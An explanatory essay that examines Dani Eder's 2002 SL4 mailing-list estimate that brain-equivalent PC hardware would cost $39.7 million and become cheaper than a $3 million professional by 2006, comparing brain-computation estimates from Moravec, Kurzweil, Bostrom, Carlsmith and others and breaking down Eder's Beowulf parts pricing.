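# What human-equivalent computing cost in 2002, and when it was expected to become cheaper than human labour

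## The question and the 2002 estimate in outline

Human-equivalent computing is hardware that performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to need. By 2002 the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had each tried to work out when such hardware would exist. Dani Eder asked the narrower question of when it would cost less than employing a person.

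In *Hardware Progress*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 27 March 2002, Eder calculated that enough ordinary PC parts to match a human brain's computing power would cost $39.7 million at that day's prices. He thought such hardware would become cheaper than a technical professional at $3 million, a point he called "economic crossover". The computing power a dollar buys therefore had to double about 3.5 times. He expected planned improvements in chip manufacturing to achieve this within four years, by the spring of 2006.

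### Who was asking

SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4", a grade for how startling an idea about the future is) was a mailing list for people who took the prospect of machines more intelligent than their makers seriously. They called the arrival of such machines the Singularity. *What is the singularity?*, a message to a similar but older list called Extropians, summarizes the reasoning. If computing speeds double every two years, and artificial researchers running on those computers then take over the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three. The writer admitted that the people who followed this series to infinity were only half serious.

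Eder expected the first such researcher to start work when it was worth paying for. He said so outright in a January 2003 message, and his economic argument put the Singularity between 2015 and 2030. In *Dating TEOTWAWKI* (2003), whose acronym stands for "the end of the world as we know it", mike99, who signed himself Michael LaTorra, quoted the message and replied. He found the approach reasonable but the numbers too uncertain to be of much help.

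The March 2002 message was one of a series in which Eder tracked the price of a gigaflop, a standard unit of computing speed explained below. He had put the price at $600 four months earlier and $437 two months earlier, and now put it at $397. The series, or at least its heading, was still in use in January 2004, when Rogers, in *Hardware Progess* (2004), argued with other SL4 members about what such figures measure. The thread's misspelt title includes a price of $165.

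Little is certain about Eder. The March message has a Yahoo address and the signature "Daniel", but no affiliation. But a Dani Eder had been writing about rockets for a decade on Usenet, the discussion network that preceded web forums. Eder's four posts in *Business in space* (1991) are signed from Boeing's Advanced Civil Space Systems group in Huntsville, Alabama, and three have "Boeing AI Center" in the header. In *Boeing TSTO* (Eder, 1993) he claimed several of the company's ideas on space transport as his own, and in *Jet-Assisted Launch Vehicles* (Eder, 1995) he described a study of a launcher lifted by ten fighter-jet engines. In *Read this*, a message to another list, Timothy recommended a long catalogue of space transport methods, dated June 1994, which NASA kept on a public server as "eder_transport_list".

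The 2002 estimate is probably by the same Eder who priced a catapult for a small spaceplane in 1991, since the name is uncommon and the two estimates are alike. A sceptic had doubted that anyone could build the catapult for under $10 million. Eder priced the parts at $940,000 in all: 700 cubic yards of reinforced concrete at $100 a yard, a Kevlar rope at $100 a pound and an axle at $75 a pound. He then took off 60 per cent for volunteer labour and scrounged hardware. The 2002 estimate for a human-equivalent computer also combines shop prices with a few bold round numbers.

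SL4's members were mostly interested in minds. About an hour and a quarter after Eder sent the message, Eugene Leitl forwarded it to another list, named after the Beowulf cluster, whose members knew what clusters of PCs cost and what they could do. The first reply printed in the archive's thread came from Robert G. Brown of the physics department at Duke University. He was well placed to judge, since in *Eden* (2001) he described himself as probably the largest consumer of computing cycles on his campus, with a single calculation at one time spread over more than a hundred machines. Rocky McGaugh, who joined in that afternoon with a one-line joke in *Hardware Progress* (McGaugh, 2002), worked for Atipa, which sold cluster parts.

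Brown, in *Hardware Progress* (2002), objected to much of the arithmetic and advised against adopting the measure widely. He also assumed that Eder had offered the idea "more for fun than as a serious statement", and agreed that it was fun. That seems a fair description of its standing. These were informal posts, written quickly and without references, and Eder's forecast is only as reliable as the estimates in it. But he gave a number for every part, which many more serious predictions of the period did not, and Brown began to challenge those numbers in less than two hours.

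### Measuring speed

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or flop, and flop/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. A gigaflop per second (Gflop/s) is a billion flop/s, and a teraflop per second (TFlop/s) is a trillion. Dongarra's chart of sixty years of computers has an axis running from a thousand flop/s to a thousand trillion.

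Older estimates of the brain often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any single step in a program. Most steps are operations other than floating-point arithmetic, such as fetching data, comparing values or jumping to another part of the program. A calculation may need several instructions for each flop, and some processors can carry out several flops with one instruction, so there is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and flop/s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a survey of hardware prices by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that keeps MIPS per dollar and flop/s per dollar separate for this or a similar reason.

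A computer's speed can be given as peak or sustained, even in the same unit. Peak speed is what its processors could do if they never had to wait for memory or for one another, and sustained speed is what they do on a real program. The Space Simulator at Los Alamos, a cluster of 294 processors that Warren, Fryer and Goda built for astrophysics, had a peak speed just below 1.5 TFlop/s. In October 2002 it reached 0.665 TFlop/s, less than half its peak, on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large system of linear equations. That result made it the 85th fastest computer in the world. Matching Eder's estimate of 100 TFlop/s for the human brain would have taken about 67 Space Simulators at peak speed.

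### Why supercomputing had become cheap

The Space Simulator was a Beowulf cluster: a parallel computer built from ordinary PC parts joined by an ordinary network. The term never referred to one design. *Linux Journal* called the Beowulf class a rough guideline and gave as an example Loki, an earlier Los Alamos machine of 16 Pentium Pro nodes, most of whose components came from Atipa. (A node is one of the computers that make up the cluster.)

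The computer designer Gordon Bell, in *A Brief History of Supercomputing*, traced the Beowulf project to 1993, when NASA wanted a workstation that would deliver 1 Gflop/s for less than $50,000. A $40,000 cluster of 16 nodes with Intel 486 processors was running the next year. By December 2000, 28 of the 500 leading supercomputer sites had Beowulfs, and Bell estimated that several thousand existed in all, since any technical high school could buy the parts and assemble them.

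He attributes the low price as much to software as to chips. The makers of proprietary supercomputers sold few of each model, and each model needed its own costly programs, which tied customers to the maker. A Beowulf used processors already mass-produced for offices and homes. It ran Linux, which is free, and standard tools for passing messages between nodes, so a program written for one cluster would run on another. Sterling and Savarese compared machines of the same generation with the same number of processors and amount of memory. For the same peak speed per node, a vendor's tightly coupled system cost 8 to 12 times as much as a Beowulf, and a vendor's cluster of workstations cost about 4 times as much.

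The saving applied only to work that divides into pieces with little need to communicate, because the ordinary network in a Beowulf is slow. Bell still recommended the old type of supercomputer for programs that could not be split up this way.

Calvin University's *Microwulf*, a page about a small cluster built there, lists what a gigaflop cost on several well-known machines. With Bell's figures added, the fall looks like this:

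| Machine | Year | Price | Speed in Gflop/s | Price per Gflop/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | about $3 million | 0.1 (peak) | about $30 million | Bell |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | over $17 million | 3.9 (peak) | over $4.3 million | Calvin University |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | 1997 | about $5 million (estimate) | 11.38 (measured) | about $439,000 | Calvin University |
| KASY0, a Beowulf at the University of Kentucky | 2003 | $39,454 | 187.3 (measured) | about $210 | Calvin University |

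The prices are not adjusted for inflation and the speeds mix peak with measured values, so the table is useful only for orders of magnitude. It shows why someone in 2002 might think a brain's worth of computing was coming within reach. Eder's crossover price of $3 million happens to be what a Cray-1 cost in 1976, but at crossover that sum would have to buy a million times the Cray-1's speed.

Cluster builders routinely thought in these terms. Later that year, a member of the Beowulf list asked whether anyone had figures for the top 500 machines in flop/s per dollar, and whether that wasn't the point of a Beowulf. Brown answered yes three times in *Top 500 trends* (2002).

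### Moore's law and the price of computing

People often use the term "Moore's law" loosely for this fall in price. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. His claim concerns transistors, which make computing cheaper only if designers get more operations per second out of them and manufacturers pass the gain on to buyers.

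In a second message to the *Hardware Progress* thread (Brown, 2002), Brown remarked that manufacturers generally raise speed and hold the price of the product steady, because that protects their margins. Doubling a processor's speed at the same price halves the price per Gflop/s, just as halving the processor's price would, but the cheapest computer on sale may still cost as much as before.

Computing was also getting cheaper before chips existed. *The Progress of Computing* (2002), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, appeared three weeks before Eder's message and measured the cost of computing performance over a century and a half, both in constant dollars and in the labour needed to pay for it. Nordhaus found that performance relative to cost had improved between one and five trillion times since 1900, an average of 30 to 35 per cent a year, and that the improvement accelerated sharply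 around the Second World War, well before the first integrated circuit. Eder's forecast needs a trend like this in the price of performance, which Moore's law supports but cannot replace.

### The estimate as a formula

Eder did his sum in prose. Written out, it has this form:

**years to crossover = doubling time × log₂ (operations needed × price per operation ÷ break-even price)**

"Price per operation" here means the price of a given speed, in Eder's case dollars per Gflop/s. The break-even price is the highest price at which human-equivalent hardware can do work for no more than a person would cost. The doubling time is how long it takes for the amount of computing a dollar buys to double, and the logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings in the gap.

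With Eder's numbers, 100 TFlop/s (100,000 Gflop/s) at $397 per Gflop/s costs $39.7 million, about 13 times the $3 million crossover price. Three halvings would bring the cost to just under $5 million, and a fourth to about $2.5 million. Crossover therefore takes 3.7 doublings in performance per dollar, where Eder wrote "about 3.5". He gave no doubling time, since he argued from the chip makers' plans, but 3.7 doublings in four years would mean one roughly every 13 months.

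The estimate depends on four inputs from four different fields. The number of operations depends on the brain, and the price per operation depends on computers and how they are rated. The break-even price depends on wages and working hours, and the doubling time depends on the future of the computer industry. Each input can be wrong independently of the others, since learning more about transistors, for example, would not correct a mistake about neurons.

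Errors in these inputs affect the date by different amounts. An error of a factor of two in any of the three inside the logarithm moves the date by one doubling time, and a factor of ten moves it by about 3.3 doubling times. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so if it is twice as long as expected, the whole wait is twice as long. Errors can also cancel. Someone who overstates both the brain's computing needs and the break-even price by a factor of two will get the same date as someone who has both right, so a forecast could come true on time with most of its inputs wrong.

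A large enough error in the estimate would still delay the expected date by years. In the message that mike99 quoted, Eder acknowledged that a brain might need anything from 100 to 100,000 TFlop/s. Reaching the upper figure would take ten more doublings than reaching the lower one, or nearly eleven years at the pace implied in 2002.

The formula also covers only hardware. It gives the date when a fast enough machine becomes cheap enough, assuming someone has a program that can make it do a professional's work. Brown noticed this omission immediately and joked that it was time to start on the software, which he expected to take much longer than four years. Eder's January 2003 version adds seven years between affordable computers and the Singularity, but he described them as time to put the computers to use.

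## How much computing a brain was thought to need

Eder did not explain how he got his figure of 100 TFlop/s for the brain, saying only that it came from "optimistic" estimates. The range he gave in 2003 runs from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom (1998) had given the same lower and upper bounds in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, so Eder may have taken them from Bostrom or from someone who had read him. Bostrom got the lower bound from Moravec, who had compared a small part of the brain with computer programs that did a similar job. He got the upper bound by counting the brain's connections and the signals that cross them. Most estimates of the period used one of these two methods, and the results could differ by a factor of a thousand.

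### Scaling up the retina

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998) chose it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* because biologists understood it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. He described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, which has a million fibres. Each fibre signals when the light in one small patch of the image differs from the light beside it (an edge) or from the light a moment before (a movement).

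His calculation has four steps:

1. A million fibres make a million edge or motion detections for each image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and so 100 million instructions for the whole image.
3. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100,000 times 1,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

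The first three steps compare a piece of tissue with a program that does roughly the same thing. The fourth assumes that a given volume of brain does the same amount of computing wherever it is. It also depends on the size of the retina, which is very small. The brain is only 30,000 times as large as a sheet one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres. Moravec's ratio implies a retina of about 0.015 cubic centimetres. That is consistent with his phrase "less than a centimeter square", but he gave no exact area.

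Moravec checked his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain performed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, as Kurzweil believed, the same match would imply an efficiency of about one part in 7,000, and probably nobody could have ruled that out.

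Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory seemed to support his estimate of its speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and they probably hold most of its memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each, or 100 million megabytes in total, which is one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history. He attributed this to the way people configure computers to work at a human pace, so the agreement is weak evidence of how fast the brain computes. Eder specified his cluster by an equivalent rule, one byte of memory for each flop/s, so a 100 TFlop/s machine built to his recipe would have had both the memory and the speed that Moravec thought necessary.

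Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure was for "very efficient programs" that would reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one. Roboticists had written such programs for finding edges, but nobody knew how to write them for most of what a brain does.

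### How Moravec's figure rose

Moravec's third estimate of the computing a brain needs appears in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He recalled that when he began, in the early 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers used computers that ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS). His adviser, John McCarthy, thought these were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, because the laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and concluded that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of his colleagues' computers. His colleagues thought him horribly pessimistic.

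In the mid-1980s he redid the calculation for a book, this time starting from the retina. He estimated that its edge and motion detection took 10⁹ operations per second, scaled that up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. For his next book, in the 1990s, he scaled up by volume instead, reasoning that neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

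The last tenfold increase came entirely from comparing the brain and retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Moravec did not say which neuron counts he had used in the 1980s, but his result implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. With the counts in his 1998 paper, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, the ratio is only 1,000, and the estimate falls to 10¹². On those counts, using volume instead of neurons raises the estimate by a factor of 100. Volume may well be the better guide, since a large neuron has room for more connections than a small one. But much of the brain's volume is wiring and supporting tissue, and it isn't obvious how much computing to credit to that.

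### Counting synapses

Bostrom calculated his upper bound from the brain's components, without considering what they accomplish. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal. He counted each bit as one operation and rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

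In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this estimate "conservatively high". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book, he used 10¹⁶.

Bostrom's upper bound is about 12 times Kurzweil's 2001 figure, because Bostrom assumed five times as many synapses and five bits per signal, but half as many signals per second. Kurzweil and Moravec both assumed 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but Kurzweil allowed 200 operations per second for each synapse, while Moravec's total works out to one. Their totals differ because Kurzweil counted every event at every synapse, whereas Moravec counted the instructions a program needs to produce the same result. Moravec's method therefore leaves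 out any work that neurons do without affecting the result.

If Kurzweil's averages held for the retina, its 100 million neurons would need 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second, 20,000 times what Moravec estimated for it. The averages probably don't hold, since retinal neurons are small, but even with a tenth as many connections, the figure would be 2,000 times Moravec's.

Counting synapses can also give a low estimate. In a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected more than a dozen earlier estimates of the brain's speed or memory. One of them, made by Robert Freitas in 1996, assumes 10 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second. This gives 10¹⁴ bits per second, the same as Moravec's figure if a bit is again counted as an operation. Much of the disagreement among people who count synapses comes from the signalling rate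 they assume, which is 10 a second for Freitas, 100 for Bostrom and 200 for Kurzweil.

Moravec's kind of estimate suits Eder's question better, because an employer who buys a machine to do a professional's work doesn't care whether it imitates neurons. But the estimate assumes that someone has already worked out what each group of neurons does and written a compact program to do it. Bostrom noted that if researchers could learn to write such programs only by first simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, the programs would come after human-equivalent artificial intelligence already existed. The first such machine would then need computing power closer to the upper bound, and only its successors could run on 10¹⁴ operations per second. Eder, however, used the low figure to date the first affordable machine.

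Kurzweil's estimate of the computing a brain needed was higher than Eder's, but in the 2001 essay he expected the simple calculations in a neural network to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations on a Pentium, particularly on partly analogue chips designed for the purpose. If they cost 100 times less, the computing he thought a brain needed would cost about as much as 2 × 10¹⁴ ordinary operations per second, or $79 million at Eder's price. That is only twice the cost Eder calculated. But the saving depended on special hardware, and Beowulf clusters were attractive because they used none.

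### From MIPS to flop/s

Moravec counted instructions, while Eder priced floating-point operations. If Eder's 100 TFlop/s came from Moravec's 100 million MIPS, whether directly or through Bostrom, someone treated one instruction as one floating-point operation.

Sandberg and Bostrom tested that assumption in the Future of Humanity Institute report by comparing computers that had ratings in both units. On average, flop/s rose a little more slowly than MIPS, in proportion to MIPS raised to the power of 0.89. Katja Grace of AI Impacts used their result to convert Moravec's estimate. As Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, wrote it, after correcting what looked like a slip in the units, the relation is:

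**Mflop/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89**

Raising 100 million to the power of 0.89 gives about 13 million, and multiplying that by 2.3 gives 30 million Mflop/s (million flop/s), or 30 TFlop/s. The conversion cuts Eder's requirement to less than a third. At $397 per Gflop/s, the hardware would have cost $12 million, and the gap to his $3 million crossover would have been two doublings instead of 3.7.

The fit is loose, however. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio between MIPS and Flop/s varied by at least a factor of 100 between computers, and they preferred an exponent of 0.8 for forecasting, as the safer assumption. With that exponent, the formula converts 100 million MIPS to about 6 TFlop/s. That much computing cost $2.3 million in March 2002, which would mean that hardware had passed Eder's crossover before he wrote his message.

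It would be rash to believe this answer, because the formula has to be extrapolated well beyond most of the machines it was fitted to. Moravec put the fastest supercomputers of 1998 at only a few million MIPS. Sandberg and Bostrom also fitted shorter periods separately, and the more reliable of those exponents were all close to 1, which would put the answer back near 100 TFlop/s or somewhat above it. Grace thought it was "plenty of precision" to know that the two units were roughly comparable, since prices fell tenfold in about four years. But her forecasts covered decades, while Eder's covered only four years, so the choice of exponent could have shifted his date by the full four years.

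### Whether the retina is typical

Bostrom argued that Moravec's estimate, which was scaled up from the retina, was if anything too high. It would be too low if the retina were more redundant than the rest of the brain, because a program could then replace the retina with unusually little computing. Bostrom thought the cortex (the brain's outer layer, which handles higher thought) should be more redundant than the retina, because the retina's task of finding edges is simpler than thinking and evolution has presumably done more to optimize it.

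This is reasonable, but two pieces of brain can differ in more than redundancy. Moravec wrote that the retina was convenient to study because it lies at the edge of the nervous system and its function is straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries. By switching from neuron counts to volume, he also conceded that its cells are unusual. Kurzweil, in an essay published by Edge, described the brain as hundreds of regions, each with its own organization, types of neuron and patterns of connection. If that is right, one region is a very small sample of the brain.

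Joseph Carlsmith revisited the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he gave estimates based on the retina less weight than others, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also doubted that anyone knew how much computing it takes to do everything the retina does. That doubt affects the first three steps of Moravec's argument, which usually look safe. Moravec's programs detected edges and movement, and if the retina does more than this, his figure of 1,000 MIPS is too low even before it is scaled up to the whole brain. Some estimates based on newer neural-network models of retinal cells were much higher, though Carlsmith treated them as weak evidence.

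He also considered the possibility that neuroscientists succeed with simple models only where the brain is simple. If so, their success with the retina would be a poor guide to the cortex. But he found it plausible that they had succeeded there because inputs and outputs are easier to identify and measure in the outer parts of the nervous system.

### Too high or too low: an exchange on SL4

In June 2002, three months after Eder's message, an SL4 member named Deering argued that estimates of this kind were much too high. Eugen Leitl, who had forwarded Eder's message to the Beowulf list, quoted Deering's reasons in full and answered them point by point in *Re: The Human Brain* (Leitl, 2002).

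Deering thought a $1,000 desktop computer of 2002 was at most three doublings of computing power away from human-level general problem-solving. At Eder's price, $1,000 bought about 2.5 Gflop/s, which three doublings would raise to 20 Gflop/s. Eder's "optimistic" figure is 5,000 times higher.

Two of the reasons concerned parts of the brain that a thinking machine could leave out. Deering wrote that much of the brain regulates the body and controls movement, which is no help in designing anything. He considered much of the rest spare capacity against injury, since people can supposedly lose half their brain with only a slight drop in IQ. Leitl replied that the rest of the nervous system handles most of the low-level regulation, and that an intelligent machine would need comparable resources to model the outside world and act in it. He also pointed out that small, localized injuries can abolish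 whole abilities, so the brain's ability to adapt to damage does not mean it has parts it does not need.

Even if Deering was right on both counts, the two exclusions would together reduce the computing required by a factor of only 20, far short of the 5,000 Deering needed. Leaving out half of the brain as spare would give a factor of two, and leaving out nine-tenths of the rest as bodily housekeeping would give a factor of ten.

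The remainder would have to come from the claim that evolution produces inefficient methods which engineers could improve. Leitl asked what they were inefficient in relation to, and noted that evolutionary algorithms already beat human designers at some narrow tasks. A simpler objection is that Moravec's estimate already uses a human programmer's method to measure the retina, so it leaves out at least some of evolution's waste. Deering would have had to show that engineers could improve on the rest of the brain far more than they had on the retina, but didn't try to. A further complaint, that the brain is badly suited to solving technical problems, was not quantified, and Leitl could not see how it limited the computing required.

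Deering had a stronger argument about firing rates. Multiplying the number of neurons by their maximum rate gives too high a figure, because most neurons are idle at any given moment. If they all fired at full speed, the result would be something like a massive epileptic fit. This objection applies to estimates that assume 100 or 200 signals per second at every synapse, but not to Moravec's, which didn't count firings. Leitl answered that estimates based on the average rate were "complete hogwash" too, because they ignore the timing of signals and processing elsewhere in the cell.

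Leitl believed the requirement would turn out higher than people expected. He argued that estimates had grown as neuroscience advanced, and that the newest findings gave little ground for optimism. Moravec's figure had risen a hundredfold since the early 1970s because he changed his method of calculation, so it is poor support for the trend. Leitl offered no figure of his own, but he asked what unit Deering was measuring in and reminded him of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data.

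### Later estimates

The published range widened after 2002. The Future of Humanity Institute report gives the computing needed to emulate a human brain (reproduce its workings in software) at increasing levels of detail. A model that treats groups of neurons as units needs 10¹⁵ flop/s, one that follows each neuron's pulses needs 10¹⁸, and one that follows the electrical behaviour of small compartments within each neuron needs 10²². If the brain's chemistry matters as well, the figure rises to 10²⁵, and simulating every molecule would take 10⁴³. The experts at the workshop behind the report considered 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible. They were judging how much detail a faithful copy would require, which is a harder question than Eder's because a machine can do a person's job without copying a brain.

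AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015, last updated in 2019) gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS for published estimates. The highest comes from a proposal that tiny protein tubes inside cells work as bits that switch within nanoseconds. AI Impacts warns that some of the estimates do not look credible. Its *Costs of human-level hardware* uses a narrower range, from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵. The lower end, about 3 × 10¹³, matches Moravec's figure after Grace's conversion, and the upper end matches the emulation that includes the brain's chemistry.

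Two of the estimates on the AI Impacts page are relevant to Eder. The engineer Eric Drexler updated Moravec's approach by comparing brains with newer AI systems on several narrow tasks, and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity was below 10¹⁵ flop/s. AI Impacts measured communication instead of arithmetic, using traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. It put the brain at between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second. A typical supercomputer with the same capacity for communication would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ flop/s, from about Kurzweil's figure to just above Bostrom's upper bound. A Beowulf cluster like Eder's has a slow network, so it would presumably need more flop/s than that to communicate as well. If moving information is the brain's main strength, flop/s were a poor basis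 for pricing Eder's cheap cluster against a brain.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ flop/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ was necessary. He stressed that the evidence was far from conclusive and that he was not a neuroscientist.

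His preferred method developed from Bostrom's and Kurzweil's but assumed a much lower rate of signalling, about 10¹⁴ signals crossing synapses each second, or one per second for each of 100 trillion synapses. One operation per signal gives Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 100 operations per signal give 10¹⁶. Deering's objection to firing rates was therefore sound, and using the lower rate removes most of the disagreement between estimates based on counting synapses and those based on scaling up the retina.

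Leitl's objection had not been resolved either. Carlsmith thought that computation in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals, was probably the largest uncertainty about how much computing it takes to model when a neuron fires. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that running the network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ flop/s. A brain of 100 billion such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ flop/s, 20 million times Eder's figure. Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence, because the result was new and the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough.

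### The estimates in dollars

Eder's estimate of 100 TFlop/s therefore looks low but defensible. It is within Carlsmith's plausible range, but is only a tenth of the speed Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough. The hardware cost depended heavily on which estimate was used. With Moravec's figure from the 1980s, the hardware would already have been within half a doubling of Eder's crossover price, while with Kurzweil's it was more than 11 doublings away.

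The table prices each estimate at Eder's $397 per Gflop/s. It counts each instruction, calculation or other operation as one flop, except in the row for Moravec's converted figure.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Cost at $397 per Gflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deering, 2002 (in Leitl) | desktop PC plus three doublings | 2 × 10¹⁰ at most | $8,000 |
| Moravec, early 1970s | switching operations | 10¹² | $397,000 |
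| Moravec, mid-1980s | retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | $4.0 million |
| Moravec, 1998, converted by Grace | retina, scaled by volume, in flop/s | 3 × 10¹³ | $12 million |
| Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower bound; Eder, 2002 | retina, scaled by volume (Eder gave no basis) | 10¹⁴ | $39.7 million |
| Drexler (in AI Impacts) | comparison with narrow AI tasks | under 10¹⁵ | under $397 million |
| Carlsmith, 2020, more likely than not enough | several methods | 10¹⁵ | $397 million |
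| Kurzweil, 2001 | synapses and signals | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $7.9 billion |
| Bostrom's upper bound; Eder's upper figure, 2003 | synapses and signals (Eder gave no basis) | 10¹⁷ | $39.7 billion |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | emulation of each neuron's pulses | 10¹⁸ | $397 billion |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | emulation of electrical behaviour within neurons | 10²² | about $4,000 trillion |

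## What a gigaflop cost in 2002

Every dollar figure in the table above depends on Eder's price of $397 per Gflop/s. He divided the price of one node of a Beowulf cluster by the speed he expected from its processor. He took the prices from Pricewatch, a website that listed what computer shops were charging, and included shipping but not sales tax.

### The parts list

| Part | Specification | Price | Share of total |
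|---|---|---|---|
| Case | generic, with 300 W power supply | $30 | 4% |
| Motherboard | Aopen AK73 | $58 | 8% |
| Processor | AMD Duron, 1.3 GHz | $81 | 11% |
| Memory | three 512 MB modules of PC133 SDRAM | $227 | 32% |
| Disk | two 80 GB hard disks | $214 | 30% |
| Network | four network cards, wiring and hubs | $100 | 14% |
| Total | | $710 | |

Eder wrote $722 instead of $710 in the line where he did the division. Using $722 would have given $404 per Gflop/s, but his answer of $397 matches the correct total, so the $722 is probably a typing error or a leftover from an earlier version of the message.

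For the speed, he multiplied the processor's clock rate by the number of floating-point operations it could complete in each clock cycle. AMD's processors had three floating-point units, and Eder assumed that each needed two cycles for a calculation. That gives 1.5 operations per cycle, which he reduced to 1.375 to allow for overhead. At 1.3 GHz, or 1.3 billion cycles per second, the sum is:

**1.3 × 1.375 = 1.7875 Gflop/s per node**

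**$710 ÷ 1.7875 = $397 per Gflop/s**

Reaching 100 TFlop/s at this speed takes about 56,000 nodes, which gives Eder's total of $39.7 million. The Space Simulator had 294.

Pricing a cluster from Pricewatch was normal practice. Gottlieb had used the same site in October 2000 to cost machines for particle physics in *Comparing Clusters and Supercomputers for Lattice QCD*. But those prices covered only parts. In *The Space Simulator*, Warren, Fryer and Goda (2003) listed about $50 per node for assembly, an extended warranty, shelves and power strips, which would add 7 per cent to Eder's price. They also asked several manufacturers for quotes, and estimated that a ready-made cluster would have given them about half the performance for the same money. An employer who bought a human-equivalent computer ready-made might therefore have paid nearer $80 million, before electricity and upkeep.

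### The memory and disk rule

Eder's node has an unusual amount of storage for its speed because he followed a fixed rule of one byte of memory and 100 bytes of disk for each flop/s. By that rule, his 1.7875 Gflop/s node should have had about 1.8 GB of memory and 179 GB of disk, but it had 1.5 GB and 160 GB. Making up the difference at the same price per byte would have raised his figure to about $430 per Gflop/s.

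Memory and disks account for $441 of the $710, or 62 per cent, and the processor for only $81, so the gigaflop price Eder was tracking was mostly the price of storage. Without the disks, the same node would have cost $277 per Gflop/s.

He did not explain the rule. The memory ratio matches the one Moravec found in both computers and his estimate of the brain, which gives it some support. The disk ratio is harder to defend. At 100 bytes per flop/s, a 100 TFlop/s machine has 10¹⁶ bytes of disk, a hundred times what Moravec thought the brain's synapses could hold. The disks in Eder's 56,000 nodes would have cost $12 million, four times his crossover price for the whole machine.

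Brown could not see why Eder had chosen these ratios either. He pointed out that disk capacity had recently been growing at a different rate from processor speed and memory, and that memory was sold in many speeds and widths, each with its own best buy. He thought anyone trying to build an intelligent cluster should mostly ignore disk capacity and spend the money on the network.

The different growth rates also affect how to interpret a series of such prices. Brown gave disks as an example of a product that manufacturers improve while keeping its price the same, at around $100. Eder's two disks fit this pattern at $107 each. According to Warren and colleagues, the price of a gigabyte of disk fell from $111 in 1996 to about $1 in 2002, and that of a megabyte of memory from $7.35 to 23 cents. Both falls were larger than the factor of 16 that Warren and colleagues expected from Moore's law over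 six years. A price made up largely of memory and disk would have fallen faster over those years than the price of arithmetic alone, so part of the drop that Eder reported from one message to the next may have had little to do with faster computing.

### Why processors wait for memory

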